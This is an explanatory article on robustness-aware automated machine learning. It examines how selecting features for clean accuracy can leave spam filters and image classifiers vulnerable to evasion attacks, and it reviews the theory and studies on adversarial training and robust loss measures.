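# Robustness-aware automated machine learning: choosing features for worst-case accuracy

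## Automated pipelines, feature selection and adversarial attacks

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds a predictive model with little human help. It searches over data preparation methods, sets of input variables, model types and model settings, and keeps the highest-scoring combination. Feature selection is the step that chooses which input variables, or features, the model may use. The score is usually some form of clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robustness-aware AutoML instead uses a score that also measures performance on inputs deliberately altered to fool the model. In *Robusta*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) presented what they describe as the first AutoML framework to select features this way.

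Spam filtering is a convenient running example because spammers have a motive to evade filters. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) is a table of 4,601 emails with 57 features each. Forty-eight features give the percentage of an email's words that match a particular word, such as "remove" or "order". Six do the same for single characters, and three measure runs of capital letters. A final column labels each email as spam or not. *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999), the dataset's documentation, reports 1,813 spam emails (39.4%) and a typical error of about 7% for a trained classifier.

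The legitimate emails came from filed work and personal mail, and the donor was George Forman, who had a 650 telephone number. The word "george" and the area code "650" are therefore signs of non-spam. Hopkins and colleagues warn that anyone who wants a general-purpose filter must hide such indicators from the model or collect legitimate mail far more widely. Nothing prompts an AutoML tool to do either, because "george" raises accuracy on this table and so counts as a good feature.

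### From table to deployed filter

*Automated data processing and feature engineering for deep learning and big data* (2024) describes a typical pipeline as data processing, which includes feature engineering, followed by choosing an algorithm, setting its hyperparameters (the settings that training does not adjust) and validating the result. For the spam filter, the software cleans and rescales the columns, selects some of them, picks a type of model, trains it on one part of the emails and measures its accuracy on another part, the validation set. Then it changes something and tries again. After a final check on test emails that were not used in the search, the best pipeline goes onto the mail server. There it computes the word frequencies of each incoming email, discards the columns that the search rejected and passes the rest to the model.

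*Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019) traces the first attempt at a complete automatic pipeline to a 2009 method that chose the preprocessing, features and classifier together. *Identifying and Harnessing the Building Blocks of Machine Learning Pipelines* (2016) describes auto-sklearn, a later system that uses Bayesian optimisation (past results guide what to try next) to find the combination of preprocessors, model and hyperparameters with the highest classification accuracy.

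In *AutoML in Cybersecurity*, Saad, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-source AutoML tools on public security datasets, several of them spam collections. Only four of the tools offer automated feature selection, and they call data preprocessing one of the least mature parts of AutoML. They scored the tools by accuracy and by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes. The difference matters for spam because a filter that lets every email through would get 60.6% accuracy on Spambase but only 50% balanced accuracy.

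On a ransomware dataset, AutoGluon reached 100% accuracy, far ahead of the other tools, because it had converted a timestamp column into a number that revealed the label. When Saad and colleagues deleted the column, accuracy fell to 86.94%. The search had worked as designed, but it used only the score to choose features, so a person had to notice that this one was worthless.

### Choosing the features

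Selection has a compact mathematical form. Let M be the number of features, and let c be a vector of M zeros and ones, with a one for each feature that the model may use. Wang and colleagues drop Spambase's three capital-letter features, whose values have no upper bound, and scale the other 54 to lie between 0 and 1, so for them M = 54. Write A(c) for the validation accuracy of a model that has only the features in c. Ordinary feature selection looks for

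c* = arg max A(c), over all c in {0, 1}^M.

Trying every c is impractical because there are 2^54 subsets, or about 1.8 × 10^16. A computer that trained and scored a thousand spam filters a second would need about 570,000 years. Fixing the size of the subset helps only if that size is very small or very large. There are 316,251 ways to choose four features out of 54, but about 1.9 × 10^15 ways to choose 27, and nobody knows the right size in advance. Every practical method therefore takes a shortcut, and textbooks sort these methods into three families.

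Filter methods (no relation to spam filters) score each feature without training the final model. Huang and Huang (2026), in *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization*, use information gain,

IG(Y, A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class and H(Y | A) is what remains of it once the value of feature A is known. For Spambase H(Y) is about 0.97 bits, so a feature that settled the class on its own would score 0.97 and an irrelevant one 0. The software ranks the features and keeps the top k. This is cheap, 54 scores in all, but it judges features one at a time, and two words that carry the same information can both rank high.

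Wrapper methods retrain the model on each candidate subset and use the result as the subset's score. The simplest example is forward selection, which trains 54 one-word filters, keeps the best word, tries adding each of the other 53, and so on, for at most 1,485 training runs. It can catch words that are useful only in combination, but it can also keep an early choice that a better subset would leave out. Wrappers matter a great deal for robustness because the score can be any measurement of the trained model, including how it performs under attack.

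Embedded methods select features during training. The LASSO, for instance, adds a penalty λ · Σ|wⱼ| to the training loss of a linear model, where wⱼ is the weight on feature j and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model.

### Attacks on the finished filter

An evasion attack alters an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. Spam filters were among the first targets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of such attacks, traces demonstrations against linear spam filters back to 2004. Any claim that a model resists evasion needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what it may change and by how much. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, ε.

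Let δ be the list of changes an attacker makes to an email's features. The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single change, so a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change every feature by up to 0.05. The l0 "norm" is the number of changed features, however large each change is. The l2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed features. Budgets in different norms are hard to compare, and the choice of norm often determines which attack works.

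The standard quick attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the model's loss on input x with true label y, and θ represents the model's weights. The gradient shows which direction to move each feature to increase the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's size and moves every feature by the full ε in that direction.

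A toy logistic-regression spam filter has three features with made-up weights. It multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds the results, subtracts 1, and flags the email as spam if the score is above zero.

| Feature | Weight | Spam email | After FGSM, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "remove" | 6 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "order" | 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "george" | −8 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Score | | 0.50 | −0.35 |

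The spammer uses "remove" and "order" a little less and adds some "george", which lowers the estimated probability of spam from 62% to 41% and gets the email through. The score dropped by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05 × 17 = 0.85. For logistic regression, no other change within the same l-infinity budget lowers the score more. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n features of average absolute weight m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves by more than ε. The selection vector therefore directly affects how far an attacker can move the score.

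The best attack on the same email is different if the spammer may change only one feature, but by any amount. Under this threat model, raising "george" to 0.07 is enough (the score becomes −0.06).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM in smaller steps. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and moves any feature outside the budget back to the edge. With steps of 0.02, "george" goes to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.06, which PGD reduces to 0.05. For the toy filter, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the signs of the weights never change. In a neural network, the gradient can change direction between steps, so PGD often finds harmful changes that a single step misses.

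Both attacks need gradients, so they also depend on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, computes the altered inputs on it, and sends them to the real target, which they often fool as well. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who got past ProofPoint's commercial email protection system by training a shadow model.

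An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. When the defence is feature selection, the attacker knows c. This knowledge helps most when the attacker can change only a limited number of features, because a spammer who does not know c may use every allowed change on words that never reach the model. Evaluations that skipped adaptive attacks have missed weaknesses before. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that circumvented 13 published defences with attacks tailored to them.

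Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every alteration the threat model allows. An attack tries only some of those alterations, so accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and sometimes a very loose one. Wang and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD, both as transfer attacks, against a model using the same selected features of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with the same budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 63.20% under FGSM and 36.74% under PGD. The FGSM figure alone would have made the model seem far more robust than it was, and even 36.74% is only an upper bound. On Spambase the two attacks gave nearly the same result, 69.10% and 68.03%, but a stronger attack might still reduce accuracy further.

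### Training against attacks

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to raise its loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to clean examples and half to FGSM examples, which they recomputed as the model changed. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this cut a neural network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had little effect, with an error of 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another. The effects of random changes on the loss mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses each change to raise it.

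The 17.9% error rate slightly understated the hardened network's vulnerability. FGSM examples computed on the original network and transferred to the hardened one produced 19.6% errors, more than FGSM examples computed with the hardened network's own gradients.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put the idea into the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

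The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed change to each input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. For continuously differentiable losses, Danskin's theorem justifies finding the worst input and then taking an ordinary training step on it. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective, but it requires a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and the trained model usually loses some accuracy on clean inputs.

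Adversarial training changes a model's weights but not its features. If the table contains "george", adversarial training can teach the model to rely on it less, but a person or a program has already chosen it as an input. Wang and colleagues criticise the standard defences in general for leaving out feature selection.

The alternative is to replace A(c) in the search with R(c), the robust accuracy of a model restricted to the features in c. The vector and the 2^54 candidates stay the same, but each evaluation becomes harder. Computing R(c) exactly is intractable for most neural networks, so the search has to use a robust loss that approximates it. The questions are then which features the search keeps when it maximises robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy, how much better the resulting model withstands an attacker who knows what was done, and how much clean accuracy it loses.

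## Why features chosen for clean accuracy can fail under attack

Some features predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. Clean accuracy does not measure how easily a feature can be changed, so a search that maximises it keeps these features whenever they improve accuracy. A more thorough search tends to find more of them. This argument against selecting features by clean accuracy alone holds in some settings but not others, depending mostly on what the attacker can change.

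### Strong and weak features

An imaginary spam filter can measure 101 features of an email. Half of all emails are spam. One feature, the strong one, averages 1.5 in spam and −1.5 in legitimate mail. The other 100 are weak and average 0.3 and −0.3 respectively. Within spam and within legitimate mail, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The filter adds up the features it uses and flags the email if the total is above zero. An attacker can alter any email, spam or not, by moving each feature by up to ε = 0.5 (an l-infinity budget).

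With the strong feature alone, the filter is right when a normal variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1 is above zero. The probability of this is Φ(1.5) = 93.3%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The attacker can lower the mean only to 1.0, so robust accuracy is Φ(1.0) = 84.1%.

The 100 weak features do better on clean mail. Their average has a mean of 0.3, and averaging 100 independent values divides the standard deviation by 10, to 0.1, so clean accuracy is Φ(3) = 99.9%. But the attacker can move each feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction, which lowers the mean of the average from 0.3 to −0.2 and reduces accuracy to Φ(−2) = 2.3%, the robust accuracy.

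Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed almost the same situation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, say 0.95, and each of their d weak features has a mean of η times the label. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% clean accuracy once η reaches 3/√d. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean, which drops accuracy below 1%. This change can be tiny when there are many weak features. With d = 10,000, η only has to be 0.03, so a change of 0.06 per feature is enough.

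They also prove that ordinary training produces the fragile classifier. When η is at least 4/√d, a support vector machine (a linear classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between the classes) trained to minimise the usual loss gets over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. If it is trained to minimise the worst-case loss instead, it gives the weak features zero weight and gets an accuracy of p with or without an attack.

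Real data can behave like this too. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all 784 pixels to tell handwritten fives from sevens. It classified 92.10% of the test images correctly, but only 14.95% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had put weight even on pixels almost uncorrelated with the label.

### What clean accuracy leaves out

Suppose the imaginary filter uses 25 weak features instead of 100. Its clean accuracy is then Φ(0.3 × √25) = Φ(1.5) = 93.3%, the same as for the strong feature alone. Its robust accuracy is only Φ(−0.2 × √25) = Φ(−1) = 15.9%, compared with 84.1% for the strong feature. A search that compares the two subsets by clean accuracy has no basis for choosing the more robust one, however much validation data it has. Adding a 26th weak feature gives the fragile subset the higher clean accuracy.

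The standard vocabulary for this comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each input:

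E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. In the spam example, the strong feature's average correlation is 1.5 before the attack and 1.0 after it, so it is robust. A weak feature goes from 0.3 to −0.2. (Ilyas and colleagues also rescale all features to the same variance, which doesn't affect the signs.)

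The simplest training loss in their framework is −E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))], where b is a constant and w_f is the weight on feature f. Each feature affects this loss only through its weight and its usefulness. The loss does not depend on whether an attacker can reverse the feature, so minimising the loss puts weight on robust and non-robust features alike.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image datasets contain such features. They took training images from CIFAR-10, altered each one very slightly so that a standard network classified it as some other class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

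| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would get 10%. The last row is the most convincing because everything a person can see in its training images points consistently to the wrong class, so the network can only have learned to classify ordinary images from the tiny alterations. The random version is less conclusive because its alterations may also carry a little robust information. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that measured this effect and found it small.

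A second experiment is closer to feature selection. The researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relied on, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network did well on clean test images and was much more robust than one trained on the original images. Removing features can therefore make a model more robust without changing how it is trained, but the researchers needed an adversarially trained network to decide which features to keep.

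These features also differ from the columns of a table. In a neural network, Ilyas and colleagues treat the values in the second-to-last layer as the features. Each one can depend on every pixel, so no selection vector over pixels could remove them individually. Selecting columns from Spambase is more direct, but a model can still combine columns in fragile ways. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that under their definitions, adding a robust feature to a useless but easily altered one can form a useful, non-robust feature, which a column-by-column check could miss.

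The theory has critics. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features at all, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the word "useful" and argues for measuring a feature's usefulness across several ways of training a model, since a pattern that helps in only one of them may not be a real property of the data. This objection matters more for the philosophy of adversarial examples than for AutoML, because AutoML software picks whatever raises the score of the model it is training, even if the pattern helps only that model.

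### More search, more weak features

Forward selection on the imaginary filter would pick the strong feature first and then add weak ones, because each addition raises clean accuracy. Suppose the filter weights each feature by its average in spam, which is the most accurate linear rule for this data. With k weak features, clean accuracy is Φ(√(2.25 + 0.09k)) and robust accuracy is Φ((1.5 − 0.06k) / √(2.25 + 0.09k)).

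| Weak features added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 69.4% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 28.2% |
| 100 | 99.96% | 9.0% |

Every step of the search improves validation accuracy. However, the filter would have been by far the most robust if the search had stopped after one feature, and it is least robust after the most thorough search.

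If every weight is positive, the attacker lowers the average score for spam from Σ wᵢμᵢ to Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − ε), where μᵢ is the average of feature i in spam. Under attack, features with μᵢ above ε still raise this score, but features with μᵢ below ε lower it, however much they help on clean mail. Tsipras and colleagues accordingly propose, as a rough rule, keeping only features whose correlation with the label is at least ε.

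The researchers tested this on images of fives and sevens. They ranked the pixels by correlation with the label and trained ordinary linear classifiers on the top few, then on progressively more. Past a certain point, adding pixels kept raising clean accuracy but reduced robustness, as the table above shows. They also report that a classifier using a few good pixels was more robust than an adversarially trained one. That comparison is somewhat suspect, because they list the adversarially trained classifier's test accuracy as 70.05% on clean images and 74.65% under attack, and a worst-case attack on a linear classifier cannot raise its accuracy. The result about adding pixels doesn't depend on those numbers.

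In this example, a filter method that ranks features one at a time and keeps a handful would choose the strong feature and stop, so it would do well under attack despite never considering one. Wrapper methods are better at finding features that are useful in combination, so they would be more likely to choose the hundred weak features that an attacker can flip.

In some cases, more search does less harm. The word "george" is one of the best single indicators in Spambase, so a ranking by individual strength would put it near the top, but a spammer who knows about it can simply type it. More search does more harm only if weak features are plentiful and the attacker can change many of them at once.

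### Do accuracy and robustness have to conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their data model, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p) against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can also be 95%, and the strong feature alone achieves both.

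The proof relies on this attacker being able to make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. If a classifier uses these features to gain accuracy on clean data, it loses many times that gain when the attacker swaps them. This tradeoff applies to every type of classifier, even with unlimited training data.

The trade-off also appears in trained neural networks, though its size varies a lot. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.20% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under attack for a standard network, against 79.57% and 41.93% for an adversarially trained one. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 29.45% to 95.05% and barely changed clean accuracy (99.31% without it, 99.36% with it). When they used only a small part of the training data, adversarial training sometimes improved clean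 accuracy.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives the main theoretical reply. If the data are r-separated, meaning that no input of one class lies within 2r of an input of the other, then some classifier is right on every input and stays right under every change of size up to r. This classifier labels each point by the class whose inputs are closer, and a change of size r cannot take an input more than halfway to the other class. Its underlying score also changes gradually, by at most 1/r per unit of distance near the data, so robustness doesn't require an unusual function.

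The two theorems are compatible because they concern different data. Normal distributions overlap everywhere, so the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model are not separated by any distance. Which theorem applies better to spam depends on whether nearly identical emails can have different labels. Sometimes they can, since a newsletter may be spam to one recipient but not to another.

Clean accuracy cannot identify a robust classifier even when accuracy and robustness are fully compatible. Ilyas and colleagues describe separable data on which one perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly robust, but many others are just as accurate. Training with any standard loss leads to one of the fragile classifiers, so finding the robust one requires robust training.

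Removing features can never raise the best robust accuracy possible in principle, because a classifier that has all the features can ignore some of them. Removal can lower it, because two emails that differ only in the deleted columns become identical to the classifier. Feature selection can improve robustness only because real training procedures produce classifiers that rely on features they should ignore. If worst-case training worked perfectly and had no drawbacks, there would be no security reason to select features.

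*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) supports a more optimistic reading. For the models it covers, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from the non-robust features, and it is small if those features contribute little to clean accuracy. The trade-off is larger when non-robust features are also useful for clean accuracy. The paper leaves open how to identify such features and what robust features could replace them without losing accuracy.

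### Does using fewer features help?

In the imaginary filter, one strong feature beat a hundred weak ones under attack because the l-infinity budget let the attacker change every feature by the full amount at once. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the attacker has to spread a fixed amount of change across the features. The strong feature still gives 84.1% accuracy, but the hundred weak features now give Φ(3 − 0.5) = 99.4%, so they are the better choice.

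Another way to compare the two filters is by how much a typical spam email must change before each one stops flagging it. The l1 norm in this table is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Norm | One strong feature | 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity (largest single change) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| l2 (Euclidean distance) | 1.5 | 3 |
| l1 (total change) | 1.5 | 30 |

Counting edits favours larger feature sets as well. Suppose a filter has a list of 12 suspicious words and flags any message that contains at least five of them. A spam message contains all 12, so the spammer has to remove eight to get it through. Feature selection then cuts the list to four words, and the new filter flags a message with at least two. Now three removals are enough. The smaller filter may be just as accurate on ordinary mail, but it is much less work to evade. (An l-infinity budget is useless for features like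 these. A word is either present or absent, so any limit below 1 allows no changes and a limit of 1 allows all of them.)

Researchers disagreed for years about whether feature selection makes models easier to attack. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) review the dispute and take a side in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*. Biggio and colleagues found in 2014 that feature selection made classifiers easier to evade. They used binary features and counted how many the attacker changed. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2016 wrapper method scores subsets partly by simulated attacks, came to a similar view of ordinary feature selection. Bhagoji and colleagues, however, reported in 2017 that reducing the number of dimensions made models more robust.

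Bao and colleagues argue that the comparisons behind the pessimistic view were unfair because they measured the total change needed to fool models of different sizes. They instead divide that change by the largest change possible. For a model with f features that all lie between 0 and 1, the largest change is f for the l1 norm, √f for l2 and 1 for l-infinity. Dividing this way reverses the ranking of the two word-list filters. The larger filter is far more secure by number of removals, with eight compared with three, but less secure by proportion, because eight out of 12 is 67% of its list and three out of four is 75%.

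They tested the idea with logistic regression on three datasets, using the LASSO penalty to produce models of different sizes and then searching for the smallest change that fooled each one. On images of sevens and nines, they compared a model that used all 784 pixels with one that used 10:

- In the l1 norm, the full model took about three times as much total change to fool. After normalisation, the 10-pixel model came out four times as secure.
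- In the l2 norm, the total change was roughly the same for all models except the smallest, which needed less. After normalisation, the 10-pixel model came out seven times as secure.
- In the l-infinity norm, the 10-pixel model came out ten times as secure.

The l1 figures are inconsistent. If the full model needs three times the total change, dividing its distance by 784 and the small model's by 10 should make the small model look about 26 times as secure, not four. One sentence in the paper also gives the wrong direction for the change in raw l-infinity distance. Normalisation leaves that norm unchanged, so the tenfold gain must be present both before and after normalisation. Even so, the raw results show the same pattern as the table for the imaginary filter, with a large feature set best in l1, worst in l-infinity and in between in l2.

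Most of the dispute comes from the two sides using different threat models. The l-infinity gain is real and needs no normalising. The claimed gains in l1 and l2 exist only as proportions, and deleting three words takes a spammer the same effort whether they make up 75% of the filter's list or much less. Bao and colleagues defend proportions by pointing to detection. They show that altered inputs differ more, statistically, from genuine ones when the model has fewer features, so a separate detector should find them more easily. This helps only defenders who run such a detector.

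They also combine the three norms into one security score by averaging the normalised distances. By that score, the 10-pixel model is five times as secure as the full one and loses about 4.5% in accuracy. On a ransomware dataset with 232 features, cutting to 10 makes the model about 3.5 times as secure and lowers accuracy by about 6%. On malicious PDF files, it raises security by 70% and lowers accuracy by 0.3%. However, measured by the attacker's total effort, the 10-pixel model was easier to fool than the full one in two of the three norms, l1 and l2, which the averaged score obscures.

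Their paper makes a better argument for small feature sets, based on limited training data. They drew ten points from each of two classes that differed in one feature and had identical distributions of a second. A support vector machine trained on both features tilted its boundary to fit noise in the second, which gave an attacker something extra to exploit. With only the first feature, the boundary was close to the ideal one. Tsipras and colleagues make the same point about weakly correlated pixels: in a finite sample, some useless features will correlate with the label by chance, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 50 heads. Selection has no downside in this case, because removing such features doesn't reduce accuracy on new data.

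Bao and colleagues also suggest an asymmetric approach for security tasks, where the attacker usually wants only one type of error. The defender would remove only the features that indicate harmless behaviour. On Spambase, that would remove "george" and "650", so a spammer would have no harmless-looking terms to add to a message.

### A recent comparison of reduction methods

*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four common ways of reducing features with five types of classifier, using over 11,000 malware samples from 16 classes, each sample with more than 260 features. One method ranks features individually by mutual information (the same idea as information gain). Permutation importance shuffles the values of one feature and records how much the model's performance drops. Recursive feature elimination trains a model,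 discards the least important feature and repeats. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original features with fewer combinations of them.

They report the results as a mitigation score:

(clean score − score under attack, before reduction) − (clean score − score under attack, after reduction).

A positive mitigation score means that the attack does less damage after the reduction, but the model can still be less accurate under attack than it was before. Suppose the reduction lowers accuracy from 95% to 70% on clean data and from 60% to 45% under attack. The damage shrinks from 35 points to 25, so the mitigation score is +10, even though the new model is worse in both conditions. A classifier that gave every input the same label would score +35, because altering the inputs couldn't change its accuracy.

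Meymani and Razavi-Far state that the score measures relative improvement, not absolute performance, but they give no table of accuracy under attack, so readers cannot tell which positive scores accompany low accuracy under attack. Mutual information and permutation importance had positive scores in most settings. PCA and recursive elimination often had negative ones, especially when the attack altered the test data. Support vector machines benefited from all four methods when measured by accuracy. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did not benefit consistently from any of them.

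Mutual information did well, as we would expect from the hypothetical filter, because ranking features individually favours strong ones. But recursive elimination should also discard weak features first, and it did badly, so mutual information may have matched the expectation by luck.

The attacks are a bigger limitation. Two of the three types, flipped training labels and a hidden trigger, corrupt the training data, which is a different problem from evasion. The third is a very weak form of evasion. It adds the same number to every feature of every test input, using the number between −ε and ε that does the most harm on average. If an attacker added 0.5 to all 100 weak features of every email in the imaginary example, almost all legitimate mail would look like spam, but spam would become easier to recognise, and accuracy would be about 51%. A proper l-infinity attack with the same budget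 reduces it to 2.3%. If half of the weak features were lower in spam instead of higher, the uniform shift would cancel out and do no damage. Meymani and Razavi-Far leave other evasion attacks to future work, so their results provide little evidence about how feature reduction fares against a competent evader.

### Attacks on models from automated search

The best-known evidence that automated search produces fragile models comes from neural architecture search, a different part of AutoML. It looks for the best layout of a neural network, meaning which operations the network contains and how they connect. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from 10 search methods with seven hand-designed networks on three image datasets. One of the 10 methods drew layouts at random from the search space.

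The searched networks were usually a little more accurate, scoring between 96.7% and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed ones. They were also easier to attack. PGD attacks targeting the network's second most likely class succeeded against the searched networks over 90% of the time, and those targeting the least likely class succeeded over 75% of the time. The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. Out of 1,000 images, more than 300 led to successful attacks on seven of the searched networks, compared with fewer than 10 for the hand-designed ones. The gap narrowed with larger attack budgets, as the success rate approached 100% against all the networks.

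Pang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to a shortcut in the search. Fully training every candidate would take too long, so most methods judge candidates early in training and favour those that learn quickly. These networks tend to be shallow and wide, with many connections that skip over layers. Their loss changes smoothly with the input, so attackers can use the gradient as reliably as training does. To test this explanation, they modified the layout found by DARTS, a popular search method, making it deeper and replacing the skip connections. The success rate of the PGD attack fell from 100.0% to 82.0% when it targeted the second most likely class, and from 86.7% to 65.6% when it targeted the least likely one. But the same changes made the network more vulnerable to corrupted training data.

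If gradients are a poor guide on the hand-designed networks, PGD may miss harmful changes and overstate their robustness. Pang and colleagues also used an attack that uses only the network's outputs, and the searched networks were again more vulnerable overall. But that attack estimates the gradient from many queries, so it could fail for the same reason. The results show that the searched networks were easier to attack with these methods, but it is less certain how much the true robust accuracies differ.

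The study is only an analogy for feature selection, because every network received every pixel. The suspected cause, a preference for fast learning, also has no counterpart in the argument about weak features, and the study covers only the search methods of its time. But the general pattern carries over to feature selection, since a search optimised one number and the networks it selected shared a weakness that the number did not measure.

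*Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset with the clean and robust accuracy of many adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a standard architecture search space. Researchers can look up both scores for a candidate network instead of training and attacking it, so testing a search method that accounts for robustness takes little compute.

AutoML for tabular data seems to lag well behind in adversarial robustness. In 2025, Saad and colleagues listed the lack of mechanisms for it among the field's persistent problems. Huang and Huang wrote in 2026 that most frameworks prioritize predictive performance and give limited consideration to robustness, although by robustness they mean consistent results across repeated runs.

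Saad and colleagues also warn that automatically generated models are easier to probe and copy than handcrafted ones. But they ran no attacks, and they support the comparison by citing Pang and colleagues' study of image networks. Neither study measured how well a spam filter built by a tabular AutoML tool resists evasion. The result could differ from the one for images because the tools Saad and colleagues tested mostly chose decision trees and tree ensembles. Trees have no useful gradient, so FGSM and PGD do not work on them directly. A proper test would need a transfer attack or a method designed for trees.

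## What a robust loss measures

A search for robust features would ideally compare subsets by their robust accuracy, R(c). This is rarely practical, so searches use measures that are easier to compute, each of which ranks some subsets wrongly.

### Natural error and boundary error

The robust radius of a model at an input is the size of the largest change that leaves a correct answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues define it as

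φ(x, y) = the largest r for which the model gives label y to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

and set it to 0 if the model already misclassifies x. The 0-1 robust error is 1 if φ(x, y) < ε and 0 otherwise. Its average over all inputs is 1 minus the robust accuracy. This takes the worst case over the changes to each input, but an ordinary average over the inputs (a worst-group loss, by contrast, averages within each group of inputs and then takes the worst group).

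A radius can fall short of ε for two reasons. Either the model is wrong on the unaltered input, which makes the radius 0, or it is right but some change within the budget makes it wrong. Both cannot be true of the same input, so the two cases add up:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name "boundary error" because these inputs lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. With no attacker (ε = 0), only natural error remains.

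The imaginary spam filter with one strong feature has a natural error of 6.7% and a boundary error of 9.2%, for a robust error of 15.9%. With the hundred weak features, the natural error is 0.1% and the boundary error is 97.6%.

Minimising robust error alone can also lead to a classifier that is less accurate on natural inputs, as in a toy example from Zhang, Xing and colleagues. Inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches every ε, which makes ten stripes if ε is 0.1. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of an edge. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of only 50%, because no attack can change its answer.

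In feature selection, the equivalent of this constant classifier is the empty subset. On Spambase, a filter that uses no features and lets every email through has a robust accuracy of 60.6%. Any subset with a lower robust accuracy does worse under attack than using no features at all.

The stripes example also shows that robust error makes sense only if no allowed change to an input alters its correct label. Moving an input into the next stripe changes its true label, so a classifier that follows the stripes is right to change its answer, but robust error counts this as a failure. Similarly, a filter is right to accept a message once a spammer has deleted the whole sales pitch, but robust error counts this as a failure if such deletions are allowed.

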